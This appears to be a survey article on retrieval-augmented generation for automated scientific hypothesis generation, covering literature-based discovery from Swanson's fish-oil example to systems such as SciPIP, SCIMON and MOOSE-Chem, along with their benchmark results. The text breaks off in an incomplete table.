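# Retrieval-augmented generation as a source of domain knowledge for automated scientific hypothesis generation

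## What retrieval is and how machines came to propose hypotheses

Automated hypothesis generation is the use of computer programs to propose claims that scientists could test. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is one way to build such a program. The program searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and adds what it finds to a language model's input before the model writes. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues.

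Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and the mining of papers for hypotheses have separate histories. In the 1980s, an information scientist began searching papers for unnoticed hypotheses, mostly by hand. RAG got its name in 2020, and its early uses included answering trivia questions.

### Proposing is not testing

*A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in defining a hypothesis as a tentative explanation or prediction that evidence could show to be false. "Fish oil delays attacks of Raynaud's syndrome" meets this definition because researchers could give some patients fish oil and others a dummy oil, chill their fingers, and time the attacks. "Diet affects circulation" hardly meets it, because nearly any result would fit. A research idea is a hypothesis or question plus a plan for pursuing it.

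A model can write the fish-oil sentence in seconds, but testing it took 32 patients and 17 weeks. A program that "generates hypotheses" only proposes them, and a proposal can be new, sensible, well sourced and wrong. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *AI for Auto-Research* that idea generation has attracted more tools than any other part of producing research and is also the hardest part to verify, because an idea's worth depends on experiments that nobody has run yet.

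### What a model can write unaided

Training sets the numbers inside a model, called its weights or parameters, and they stay fixed once training ends. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can write from the weights alone, without looking anything up. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that coined the term RAG. They gave the words "The Sun" to BART, a model with 400 million weights, and it completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* with no document to copy from.

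A model's training data contain little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model with a January cutoff cannot draw on a June paper, and it may propose as new something that a laboratory has reported since the cutoff. Models can also get exact results wrong. Their weights do not hold papers as files, so a model can get the gist of a trial right and the dose wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists invented answers among the standard failings of a model working alone, and adds that such a model cannot point to the passage behind an answer even when the answer is right. That last failing may be the worst for a scientist deciding whether to spend a year on an idea.

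Retrieval can also supply obscure findings. *CAR* (2026), a paper on ranking search results, summarizes earlier work as showing that retrieval is especially useful for rare facts, while a model can often answer from memory about common ones. Some of the evidence comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which compared ten models under four conditions: unaided, with one paragraph from a keyword search, with one from an embedding search (explained below), and with a background paragraph that the model had written for itself. Retrieved text significantly improved the smaller models. Those were 2022 models answering factual questions, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to current systems. But the reason for the gain still applies, because the fact that completes a new hypothesis is often rare, such as a result from a single small study in a journal that few people read. Testing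 whether access to such facts yields better ideas requires controlled comparisons.

### From query to answer

To prepare Wikipedia for RAG, Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy into 21 million passages of 100 words each and computed an embedding for every passage. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings.

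A simplified example with two numbers per text shows how the search works, though real embeddings have hundreds or more. The query "fingers turning white in the cold" might have the embedding (3, 4), a passage about "episodic digital vasospasm" (4, 3), and a passage about rust on bridges (4, −3). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths.

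cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

All three arrows have length 5. The vasospasm passage scores (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, and the rust passage scores (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0, so the search returns the medical passage although it shares no word with the query. Lewis and colleagues skipped the division and ranked passages by the numerator, called the inner product, which gives the same ranking whenever all the passage arrows have equal length. With either method, a high score means that two texts have similar content, but it is not evidence that the passage is true or would help anyone think of something new.

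The older alternative is keyword search, usually with a scoring formula called BM25, which rewards exact word matches. It would miss the vasospasm passage. Tang and colleagues still recommend it for rare strings such as proper names and identifiers, and they describe combining keyword and embedding search as a robust default, because the two methods fail in different cases.

The basic sequence then runs like this:

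1. Someone, or the system itself, writes a query.
2. The search scores the passages in the corpus against the query.
3. A selection step keeps the best few. Lewis and colleagues kept five or ten per query in training; many later systems add a second model that reorders the candidates.
4. The software pastes the chosen passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, next to the original question.
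5. The model writes its answer.

In the notation of *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, a model alone computes P(y | x), the probability of an answer y given a query x. With retrieval it computes P(y | x, d), where d is a retrieved document. Because retrieval changes the input and not the weights, an engineer can update a RAG system by swapping the corpus without retraining the model, as Lewis and colleagues demonstrated.

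A RAG system still draws on knowledge stored in the model's weights. On one set of questions, the RAG system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Combining the two sources is useful for hypothesis generation, since a proposal should go beyond its sources, but it is also risky because a claim may not come from the paper cited beside it. Kong and colleagues warn that RAG does not guarantee that the selected sources are correct or that the model represents them faithfully.

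### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The idea that a library might contain discoveries nobody has made predates retrieval-augmented generation. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called it "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of Swanson's legacy, explains the phrase as published knowledge buried in separate fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. Two sets of papers can each hold half of an argument, and the conclusion is missed if nobody reads both.

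Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, describe Swanson's 1986 example, which began with Raynaud's syndrome (A), a condition in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Working from article titles, Swanson noticed that patients with Raynaud's tend to have thick (viscous) blood and platelets that clump together readily (B). A separate group of papers described how eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil (C), lowers blood viscosity and reduces clumping. The two groups of papers did not mention or cite each other. Because A connects to B and B connects to C, fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's.

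The "perhaps" is needed because this is not a valid deduction. Plenty of things that thin the blood might do nothing for cold fingers. The hypothesis also depends on the direction of each effect. If fish oil had thickened the blood, the chain of terms would have been identical, but the sensible hypothesis would have been that patients should avoid it. Swanson knew the directions from reading the papers, but a program that only counts words does not have that information.

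Researchers at Albany Medical College then ran a trial, published in full as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, and neither patients nor investigators knew who was taking which. They put patients' fingers in water baths of various temperatures and timed the onset of an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time to an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 25). Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had attacks in the test at six or 12 weeks, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

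Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to the journal that had published some of the original work, cited an early report of the trial as support for the method. That seems fair, but the trial was small and the benefit was partial, although some retellings say "cured". The Albany group also gave the known effects of omega-3 fats on blood vessels as the reason for their study and did not mention Swanson in the abstract, so the method may have anticipated the trial without prompting it.

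### Billions of candidates

Swanson's procedure, now called literature-based discovery, comes in two forms. In closed discovery, the researcher supplies both A and C, and the program looks for B terms that link them. In open discovery, the researcher supplies only A, and the program looks for both B and C. Only open discovery really proposes hypotheses, but its search can become unmanageably large. If each term connects to 1,000 others, two steps from A can reach up to a million candidates.

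Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, measured how severe this problem is. Their program stored the links between medical terms in a table, squared it as a matrix to find all pairs joined through one intermediate term, and removed the pairs that papers already linked. When the links came from a tool that extracts grammatical relations such as "X treats Y" from medical abstracts, the program produced about 1.78 billion hidden pairs for abstracts from 1960 to 1985. Merging synonyms and removing unhelpful categories of term, such as languages and geographic areas, reduced this to 224 million.

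The program found the pair of Raynaud's and fish oil, but the terms that first linked them, "patient" and "volunteer helper", were irrelevant. Blood viscosity was missing from the list because the medical vocabulary had separate entries for "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon". It appeared only after Preiss and colleagues merged the two.

Preiss and colleagues also tried the cruder and more common approach of counting two terms as related whenever they appear in the same abstract. On papers from 2000 to 2005, this gave 14.6 billion pairs. They checked these against links that text-mining tools found in papers from 2006 to 2010, and about one pair in 19,000 matched. When the program used only titles, the rate improved to about one in 570. A match shows only that later papers linked the two terms, not that anyone found the link interesting as a hypothesis.

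Filters help but have drawbacks. The best-known list of words to ignore, made for Arrowsmith, a program Swanson helped to build, had grown to nearly 9,500 terms by 2006. Thilakaratne and colleagues write that such lists are slow to make and do not transfer well to other fields. They also note that most systems rank the remaining results by similarity, which favours incremental discoveries. Kim and Song (2019), in *A context-based ABC model for literature-based discovery*, argue that programs that match on B alone return many irrelevant paths, all of which experts have to check, because the programs ignore biological context.

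### Language models and research agents

Text mining improved on word counts during the 2010s. According to Alkan and colleagues, a 2014 system called KnIT extracted factual statements from papers into a network and used it to predict which enzymes modify p53. Language models brought a bigger change, because a researcher could ask for a hypothesis in plain words and get back a sentence with reasons, where older programs gave a pair of terms. Kong and colleagues date the next shift to 2024, when The AI Scientist went from idea through experiment to finished manuscript. Most earlier systems had helped with only one task, such as literature search. By 2026 a system called FARS had run for 228 hours and produced 100 papers. Retrieval changed too. In the older pipelines that Tang and colleagues describe, a designer fixed the sequence of steps in advance. A research agent is a language model that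 searches, reads and uses tools over many steps, and its own output determines whether to search again, for what, and when to stop.

### Scoring an idea

When a machine can produce a thousand hypotheses in a morning, the hard part is choosing among them. Researchers mostly score ideas on novelty, feasibility and diversity. Novelty is how far an idea differs from prior work, and feasibility is whether somebody could carry it out. Diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, so ten rewordings of one novel proposal would score well on novelty but badly on diversity. Kong and colleagues cite work showing that ideas from language models do cluster in narrow regions of the space of possible ideas.

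Novelty and feasibility conflict because it is easy to propose original ideas that nobody could carry out. In IdeaBench, a benchmark built on 2,374 influential papers, many models scored above 0.6 on novelty but below 0.5 on feasibility.

Alkan and colleagues consider human experts the most reliable judges of hypotheses, but they report low agreement between reviewers in earlier studies. Blind review, where experts do not know whether a person or a machine wrote the idea, removes one bias. In a study by Si and colleagues with more than 100 language-processing researchers, experts rated machine ideas as significantly more novel than human ones. But Kong and colleagues cite later evidence that ideas that look promising on paper often weaken once someone implements them.

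An LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares ideas, is practical to run on thousands of them, but it tends to overrate ideas. Kong and colleagues describe a benchmark called HindSight, where LLM judges overvalued novel-sounding ideas that never led to influential work, and two other analyses that found a pervasive optimism bias. To measure novelty alone, some systems instead compute the distance between an idea's embedding and those of existing papers, the same calculation as in the cold-fingers example. An old idea in unusual vocabulary could presumably score as novel on this measure.

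Backtesting is a stricter test. A system generates predictions from the literature up to some date, and researchers compare them with later papers, as Preiss and colleagues did with those from 2006 to 2010. This scales well, but a correct idea that nobody pursued counts as wrong. A language model whose knowledge cutoff falls after the chosen date may also be recalling later findings instead of predicting them.

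Of these checks, only experiments directly test whether the hypothesis is true, but they are slow and expensive. Swanson waited two years for the first trial results, and someone else had to run the trial.

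## How a system searches for relevant literature

Swanson found his link by reading titles. A current system usually starts with a research goal of a sentence or two and has to select the ten or twenty papers that will go into the model's prompt.

### One search, step by step

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built a simple search loop that other researchers have since reused. They built it for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the study in which experts rated machine ideas as more novel than human ones. Later papers call their system the Research Ideation Agent. It received one of seven topics, such as prompting methods that reduce factual errors by language models, and searched Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers that software can query directly.

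The agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote one request at a time and saw the results before it wrote the next. It could make three kinds of request:

- A keyword query returns papers that match a few words.
- A similar-paper query takes a paper that the agent already has and returns papers like it.
- A reference query returns the papers that a given paper cites.

Keyword queries mostly find papers that share the agent's vocabulary. Following a paper's references partly gets around this, since they may include work that describes the same thing in other words. But a reference list contains only older papers, and the loop has no way to request newer papers that cite the starting paper. A later correction or failed replication therefore turns up only if it matches one of the other queries.

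Si and colleagues' agent kept the top 20 results of each request and stopped once it had 120 papers. The model then scored each paper from 1 to 10 on whether it was directly relevant, reported computational experiments, and was interesting enough to inspire new projects. For half of its ideas, the agent drew ten papers at random from the 20 highest-scoring and put their titles and abstracts in the prompt. For the other half it used no papers, because the researchers wanted more varied ideas.

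Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) adapted the loop for their system, the Creative AI Researcher, and published the model's instructions in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*. If the user supplies only a topic, such as "green chemistry", the software sends it as the first query. In later rounds the model receives the papers collected so far and the queries it has already tried, with instructions to vary the type of query, avoid overlap and keep keywords short, because long, specific phrases make the search engine fail. A goal like "test whether fish oil delays attacks in patients with primary Raynaud's" therefore has to be shortened to something like "fish oil Raynaud's", and the model uses the omitted details only when it scores the results.

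The scoring instructions favour papers that propose a new method and show that it beats earlier ones, and they assign low scores to reviews, opinion pieces and analyses. That suits research on prompting, but Yu and colleagues kept the rule for 40 topics that included geriatrics and seafloor spreading, where much of the important evidence comes from observation and there may be no earlier method to beat. A model that follows the rule strictly would also give a low score to a careful study that found no effect.

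### Indexes and the open web

Semantic Scholar covers many fields, but a search typically returns little information about each paper. The system in *MIRAI* (2026), which predicts and generates research ideas, retrieves only each paper's identifiers, publication date, title and abstract. arXiv and PubMed, two other common sources, are more specialised. arXiv hosts preprints (papers posted without waiting for peer review), mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. PubMed, from the US National Library of Medicine, indexes biomedical papers.

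Some teams build their own corpus. *SciPIP* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses 78,571 papers from nine conferences on machine learning, language processing and computer vision. *SciRAG* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searches more than 45 million papers, split into over 200 million passages. With their own corpus, designers can process every paper in advance, but a search can find only what the corpus contains. If the solution to a computer vision problem appears in an entomology journal, SciPIP's search cannot return it.

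An agent on the open web can also find program code, patents and blog posts, as well as preprints that an index has not yet added. These are sometimes better sources than the published paper. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) reconstructed how eight research ideas changed between first draft and publication. They used reports and blog posts as well as papers, because a published paper usually leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for changing course. An agent looking for a new hypothesis could use that information.

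No editor vets the open web, so a page may be false or lack a reliable date or a named author. Scholarly indexes do not guarantee truth either, since Semantic Scholar also lists arXiv preprints and even peer-reviewed papers can be wrong. An index mostly provides assurance that a record is a scholarly paper, with an identifier that a person can check.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the source by giving one model the same questions twice, once with a scholarly index and once with the open web. Ding and colleagues made a looser comparison between Perplexity Pro, a commercial product that searches the web, and OpenScholar, a research system that searches the 45-million-paper store. On computer science questions for which experts had written marking schemes, Perplexity scored 40.0 out of 100, and OpenScholar running on GPT-4o scored 52.4. On a mixed set of questions, which a language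 model marked out of five, Perplexity scored slightly higher, at 4.15 against 4.03. The two systems differ in much more than their sources, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of searching the web. Ding and colleagues could not score Perplexity's citations because it does not show the passages behind them, and they note that it may draw on non-scholarly pages.

### Choosing among hundreds of papers

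A search can easily return several hundred candidates, and systems differ most in how they cut these down.

SciPIP combines three rules. Wang and colleagues argue that an abstract mixes several subjects, so that a single embedding of it blurs them. They had GPT-4o write separate summaries of each paper's background and its main idea, and they computed an embedding for each. A search then goes like this:

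1. Similarity of meaning: the system compares the user's description of a problem with the background summary of every paper and keeps the five closest.
2. Shared keywords: it gathers keywords from the description and from those five papers, adds others that occur alongside them elsewhere in the corpus, filters out the noise, and collects papers that contain any of them.
3. Co-citation: for each paper found so far, it adds the one that other papers most often cite alongside it.

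The co-citation rule can find a paper that shares neither words nor subject with the query, but only if other scientists have already seen a connection. It would therefore presumably have missed the link Swanson found between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

The system next groups papers whose idea summaries have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and takes equal numbers from each group until it has ten, which keeps a popular approach from crowding out the rest. Suppose a search returns 100 papers, of which 80 propose roughly the same idea, 15 propose a second idea and five a third. A proportional selection of nine papers would include about seven from the largest group, while SciPIP would take three from each.

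Wang and colleagues compared this combination with similarity search on abstracts, similarity search on background summaries, and keywords alone. Ideas based on the combined search had the best balance of ratings for novelty, clarity, feasibility and relevance. The number of papers retrieved did not correlate significantly with the ratings, so ten is a convenient number rather than one shown to be best.

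The system ResearchAgent (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a paper instead of a query. Baek and colleagues chose 300 "core papers" with more than 20 citations each. A core paper had 87 references on average, too many for the model to handle well at the time, so the system kept only those whose abstracts were most similar to the core paper's. Citation count is an easily obtained sign of influence, and more highly cited core papers led to better-scoring ideas. However, GPT-4 gave those scores, and it may favor popular subjects. Citations also take time to build up, so the rule disadvantages very recent papers.

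ResearchAgent also looked for useful terms from outside the chosen papers. Software extracted entities, meaning named things such as a gene, a method or a dataset, from the titles and abstracts of 50,091 papers and counted how often each pair appeared together. For a candidate entity e, and the entities e₁, e₂ and so on that the chosen papers already mention, the ranking is

score(e) = P(e) × P(e₁ | e) × P(e₂ | e) × …

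The system scores a candidate term e by multiplying P(e), the share of all papers that mention e, by P(eᵢ | e), the share of those papers that also mention eᵢ, for each term eᵢ in the chosen papers. Suppose the chosen papers mention platelets and blood viscosity. If 2% of all papers mention aspirin, and 30% of those mention platelets and 10% mention blood viscosity, aspirin scores 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0006. "Database" might occur in 5% of all papers, but if only 1% of those mention platelets and 1% mention blood viscosity, it scores 0.000005, so the system suggests aspirin instead.

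As written, the formula gives a score of zero to any candidate that has never appeared beside one of the existing entities, however well it fits the others. In 1985 that would have excluded fish oil from any set of papers that mentioned Raynaud's. An implementation has to adjust the counts, for instance by adding a small number to each, before it can suggest a pair that nobody has written about.

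In an ablation, Baek and colleagues removed parts of the system and scored the resulting research problems out of five. The complete system, running on a GPT-4 version from November 2023, scored 4.52. It scored 4.35 without the entities and 4.41 with random entities. Removing the references lowered the score further, to 4.26, while using random references raised it to 4.35. In both cases, random material recovered about a third of the lost score. Baek and colleagues suggest that the model could ignore most of the noise and still pick up something useful by accident. A less flattering explanation is that part of the benefit came from giving the model more to write about. The results and the model are old, and the differences were small.

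Embedding similarity alone is a weak tool for ordering the final candidates. In SciRAG, a system by Ding and colleagues, a language model reads the abstracts, labels the parts that concern theory, method, experiment or application, and links papers into chains in which one supports another. Papers in the strongest chains rank highest. When Ding and colleagues replaced this step with ranking by embedding similarity, the score on a test of checking scientific claims fell from 84.1 to 73.4. They attribute the drop to papers that share terms with the question but have a different focus. Ranking such papers highly is clearly a fault when the task is to answer a question, but less clearly so when the task is to find a new idea.

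### When to stop

The simplest rule for when to stop searching is a quota, such as the 120 papers that Si and colleagues use. Yu and colleagues add a limit of 11 rounds when they search to judge novelty. In SciRAG, the model judges whether the first results are enough to answer the question. If they are not, the system follows citations one step, to the papers that each result cites and the papers that cite it.

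Longer searches do not always give better results. Ding and colleagues varied how many levels of follow-up search SciRAG could run. On yes-or-no medical questions, its score rose from 76.2 with no follow-up to 84.1 with two levels. The score fell with three or four levels, probably because loosely related papers crowded out the useful ones. A model can also use all its allotted rounds on searching and never produce an idea. Yu and colleagues gave The AI Scientist-v2, the successor to the 2024 system that wrote whole papers, three rounds per idea. Running on the language model GLM-5.2, it failed to deliver 47 of 200 ideas, and in 44 of those cases it had used all three rounds on literature searches.

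Human researchers keep searching the literature as a project develops, according to Li and Chen. In one of their cases, the researchers first asked how to turn tables into sentences when only a few hundred examples are available. Early experiments showed that a model easily learns to copy words from a table but struggles to write fluently, so they searched for papers on "few-shot language modeling", meaning language modelling from few examples. A search on the original question might well have missed those papers. Li and Chen compared 35 research agents and found none that keeps the changed idea, the evidence for the change and the reasoning together in one record. Agents rarely store searches prompted by a new difficulty, so a person reading the final idea usually cannot tell which query led to it.

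### Date filters

A date filter uses the publication dates in the index to discard papers outside a chosen period. Yu and colleagues set the cutoff at 16 June 2026 for their main test. When they checked their scoring method on the older proposals of Si and colleagues, they moved the cutoff back to 30 June 2024, because the human reviewers had judged novelty against work that appeared before July 2024. With the later cutoff, the software could have marked an idea as not novel because of a paper that appeared after the idea was proposed.

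A date filter limits only what the system can retrieve, not what the model learned in training, as Yu and colleagues point out. Baek and colleagues therefore used core papers published after 1 May 2023, because GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023.

Official publication dates can also mislead, because many papers appear as preprints months before a conference publishes them. A paper dated August may have been public since the previous autumn and may already be in a model's training data. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues tested SciPIP only on 2024 conference papers that had not been on arXiv before official publication.

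### What searches miss

Paywalls prevent systems from reading some relevant papers. For each topic, Yu and colleagues keep the 20 most relevant papers whose full text they can obtain. They found 20 for 38 of their 40 topics, but only 12 for cellular automata and 17 for decision theory. Even a full set of 20 can lack the best paper on a subject, because a paper behind a paywall is replaced by the next most relevant one that is available. Ding and colleagues also lacked access to licence-protected papers when they re-created PaperQA2, a rival system that reads full papers. Systems that use only abstracts avoid this problem but lose detail. Wang and colleagues argue that titles, abstracts and introductions seldom describe a method fully enough to build on.

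The same search loop finds different papers when it starts from an idea instead of a topic. Yu and colleagues searched a topic for up to 20 papers, had systems develop ideas from them, and then searched again from each finished idea. The second search recovered only 9–12% of the original papers. Some of this difference is legitimate, because an idea may use only a few of the papers and go in a new direction. But the low overlap is a good reason not to treat an empty result as proof that an idea is new. For six ideas, the search found no eligible paper after 11 rounds, and Yu and colleagues left those ideas unscored instead of calling them maximally novel.

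The most direct measurement of coverage comes from a physics study, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026). It used eight research projects, each planned by a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the subject. Each expert searched the literature in the usual way and listed up to 50 important papers. Separately, students gave three mid-2025 AI systems with web access the same short description of each project. The experts then judged whether the systems' suggestions were relevant.

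| System | References listed | Also on expert's list | New and relevant | Irrelevant | Citations fully correct | Invented papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 118 | 84 | 46 of 196 | 1 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 119 | 20 | 108 of 139 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 325 | 11 | 157 | 157 | 57 of 306 | 21 |

The experts listed 194 papers. The overlap was 4.3% of the combined human and AI list for ChatGPT-4o, 5.4% for Deep Research and 2.2% for Gemini. Each system found between 6% and 9% of the papers the experts had chosen. Hell and colleagues counted a match only when both title and category agreed, so a paper that an expert filed under "recent" and the AI filed under "highly cited" counted as a miss.

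The AI lists were useful despite the low overlap. The experts accepted 119 papers from Deep Research that they had not listed themselves, and rejected only 20. When two searches find relevant papers but have hardly any in common, the relevant literature is probably much larger than either list. Hell and colleagues observed that the AI systems stuck to the project's keywords, while the experts moved on to foundational work and neighbouring fields. For hypothesis generation, that difference could matter more than the number of papers found, as Swanson's example suggests.

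Hell and colleagues also checked the citations for the 641 AI suggestions that the experts had not listed. Only 33% were right in every detail. Another 64% pointed to a real paper but had at least one wrong field, most often the first author, and 3% referred to papers that do not exist. An agent that cannot match a citation to a real record may drop a good paper or attach a claim to the wrong paper.

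The problem of incorrect citations may be close to solved. In July 2026 Hell and colleagues used ChatGPT Pro 5.5 to repeat one project, on whether a certain kind of field could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe. It listed 44 papers, and all 40 that they checked had correct citations. They caution that this was a single project and that better search tools probably explain more of the gain than the language model does. Coverage barely improved, since the new system found four of the 14 papers the expert had chosen, the same number as ChatGPT-4o a year earlier. The expert's list included foundational theory papers from outside cosmology, and neither system went far beyond cosmological models.

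## Searching for papers that are not obviously related

Ranking papers by their similarity to a problem is a poor way to find new hypotheses. If researchers have already linked a paper to the problem, someone has probably tried its ideas, and a paper that contains the same information as the problem description adds little. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) make both points in *MOOSE-Chem*. They want a system to look instead for inspirations, meaning papers or findings that nobody has linked to the problem but that supply a missing part of the answer. Inspirations are hard to find because most papers with no link to a problem don't help solve it.

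*TCA-SIR* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2026) gives the example of a bridge designer who could borrow a principle from bone, which is light but resists fracture because a hard shell surrounds an open lattice. A search by topic would miss a paper about bone because it shares few words with one about bridges. A system that did find the paper would still have to work out which part of it applies to bridges.

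### SCIMON's revision loop

One of the first language-model systems to look for inspirations was SCIMON, which Wang, Downey and colleagues (2024) describe in *SCIMON*. The user supplies a description of a problem and a seed term to focus on, such as "knowledge acquisition". The system then looks for inspirations in three places:

- solutions that earlier papers proposed for similarly worded problems
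- terms directly linked to the seed term in a knowledge graph, here a network of methods and tasks extracted from papers
- titles of papers that the source of the problem description cites

The language model writes an idea from this material. SCIMON compares the idea with the 20 most similar ones in its corpus, shows the model any whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.6, and instructs it to propose something significantly different. This repeats until no earlier idea exceeds the threshold.

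Human raters found that the first revision made 55.6% of the revised ideas more novel, and a second revision did the same for 57.8% of the ideas that needed one. The added novelty was often slight. For the problem of cutting live speech into units for translation, the system first proposed a model that predicts pauses. After two more rounds, it proposed "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection", which added attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. Raters judged the idea in the real paper significantly more technical and novel than GPT-4's in 85% of comparisons. The GPT-4 version dates from March 2023, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

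Even with a better model, this design would be limited because all three sources start from something already connected to the problem, and the loop pushes the idea away from prior work without bringing in more distantly related material. Yang and colleagues object that material found this way may be too closely related to serve as an inspiration.

### One inspiration at a time

MOOSE-Chem starts from the assumption that most chemistry hypotheses combine a research background with a few inspirations:

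h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ)

Here h is the hypothesis and b is the background, meaning a research question, a short survey of existing methods, or both. The inspirations are i₁ to iₖ, and f combines them. In chemistry, k is usually between one and three.

One example is a 2024 paper on adding deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to ring-shaped molecules. The background was that the best existing methods drive the reaction with an electric current. The inspirations were ruthenium as a catalyst, an electrode with added nitrogen, and heavy water as the solution. Together they give the hypothesis that a ruthenium electrode with added nitrogen will drive the reaction in heavy water.

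Yang and colleagues want P(h | b), the probability of arriving at the hypothesis from the background alone. They derive a usable form of it in four steps:

1. If the hypothesis needs exactly these inspirations, reaching it means finding all of them, so P(h | b) equals the joint probability of the hypothesis and its inspirations.
2. They fix an order for the inspirations and write hⱼ for the draft hypothesis after the j-th. The chain rule of probability then splits the joint probability into k steps, each depending on everything before it.
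3. They assume that the latest draft sums up all the earlier papers, so each step depends only on the background and that draft.
4. They split each step into choosing a paper and working it into the draft.

The result is

P(h | b) ≈ ∏ⱼ P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, I) × P(hⱼ | b, iⱼ, hⱼ₋₁), for j = 1 to k

The symbol ∏ⱼ means multiplying over all the steps, and I is the literature available to search. The first draft, h₀, is empty, and the last, hₖ, is the finished hypothesis. The first factor is the probability of choosing the right next paper, and the second is the probability of combining it correctly. Suppose a hypothesis needs two inspiration papers, and a model chooses the right paper half the time and combines it correctly 40% of the time. Its chance of success in one attempt is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4%.

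Choosing inspirations one at a time reduces the search. Choosing two jointly from 3,000 papers means considering 3,000 × 2,999 ordered pairs, about nine million, while choosing them in sequence takes about 6,000 judgements, 3,000 for each. MOOSE-Chem by default carries 15 drafts into the next round, which raises the second pass to about 45,000 judgements. In a successor, *MOOSE-Star*, Yang and Bing (2026) calculate that choosing three inspirations from ten million papers would involve 10²¹ combinations in a joint search and 30 million judgements in a sequential one.

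This shortcut works only if the first paper looks promising by itself. If two findings are useful only together, the first pass will probably drop both.

To choose papers, the language model reads 15 titles and abstracts at a time and picks the three most useful, so one pass keeps 20% of the corpus, a second 4% and a third 0.8%. The model then drafts several ways to combine each remaining paper with the background, criticises and refines each draft, and merges the best parts. It scores the drafts and carries the best ones into the next round. *MOOSE-Copilot* (2026) treats the process as a tree in which each draft branches into several new ones.

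### Rediscovering 51 chemistry papers

Yang and colleagues tested whether MOOSE-Chem could reconstruct hypotheses that chemists had published. Chemistry PhD students split each of 51 papers from 2024, most from *Nature*, *Science* or *Nature*'s sister journals, into background, inspirations and hypothesis. The system received only the background and a corpus that mixed about 120 true inspirations with highly cited chemistry papers from *Nature*.

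The hit rate is the share of a paper's true inspirations that remain on the shortlist. With GPT-4o screening 3,000 papers, it was 95.8% after one pass, 86.9% after two and 70.6% after three. A fourth pass, which leaves about five papers, kept 52.0%. These figures are impressive, but the shortlist after two passes still has 120 papers, for a hypothesis that needs at most three. The other papers were chosen at random, so many were probably easy to reject.

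Experts then scored each finished hypothesis from 0 to 5 by how many key points it shared with the published one, where 3 meant two key points. When the system was given the correct inspirations, its best hypothesis scored at least 3 for 43 of the 51 papers. When it had to find them among 300 papers, that number fell to 21, and no hypothesis scored 5. For the deuterium paper, it proposed ruthenium particles in nitrogen-doped graphene with heavy water, which scored 3. It also added palladium membranes and machine-learning control, which the published hypothesis did not include.

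An ablation suggests that writing and merging several combinations contributed more to the gains than the step-by-step search did. With GPT-4o as the judge, the complete system's best hypotheses averaged 4.02. Limiting the system to a single inspiration step lowered the average to 3.77, and removing the writing and merging stage as well lowered it to 2.86.

### Harder tests and newer models

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, from cell biology to law. Each question has 75 candidate papers, of which two or three are true inspirations and the rest are distractors. The nearest distractors are papers that the source cites or that have similar titles, the next are from the same discipline, and the furthest are from other disciplines. A random top three would contain 4% of the true inspirations on average. GPT-4o's top three contained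 45.7%, ranging from 35% in physics to 75% in energy science. Llama-3.1-70B scored 44.9% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.9%, so scores rose little with model size.

In the first round, GPT-4o wrongly picked the nearest distractors about 26 times as often as those from other disciplines. In 56 of the 100 retrieval errors that Liu and colleagues examined, the model had judged papers by overlapping words in titles or abstracts, and in 23 it had missed a useful paper from another discipline that used different terms. Asking a language model to choose papers therefore only partly avoids the problem with similarity search.

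The best evidence for newer models comes from a different test by Yang and Bing. Each question lists 15 papers, one of them correct, and about 35% of the distractors resemble either the correct paper or the background. The table also shows results with only random distractors, and the score out of 12 that GPT-4o gave each model for how well it worked the correct paper into a hypothesis.

| Model | Correct choice, some similar distractors | Correct choice, random distractors | Combining score |
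|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.7% | 6.7% | – |
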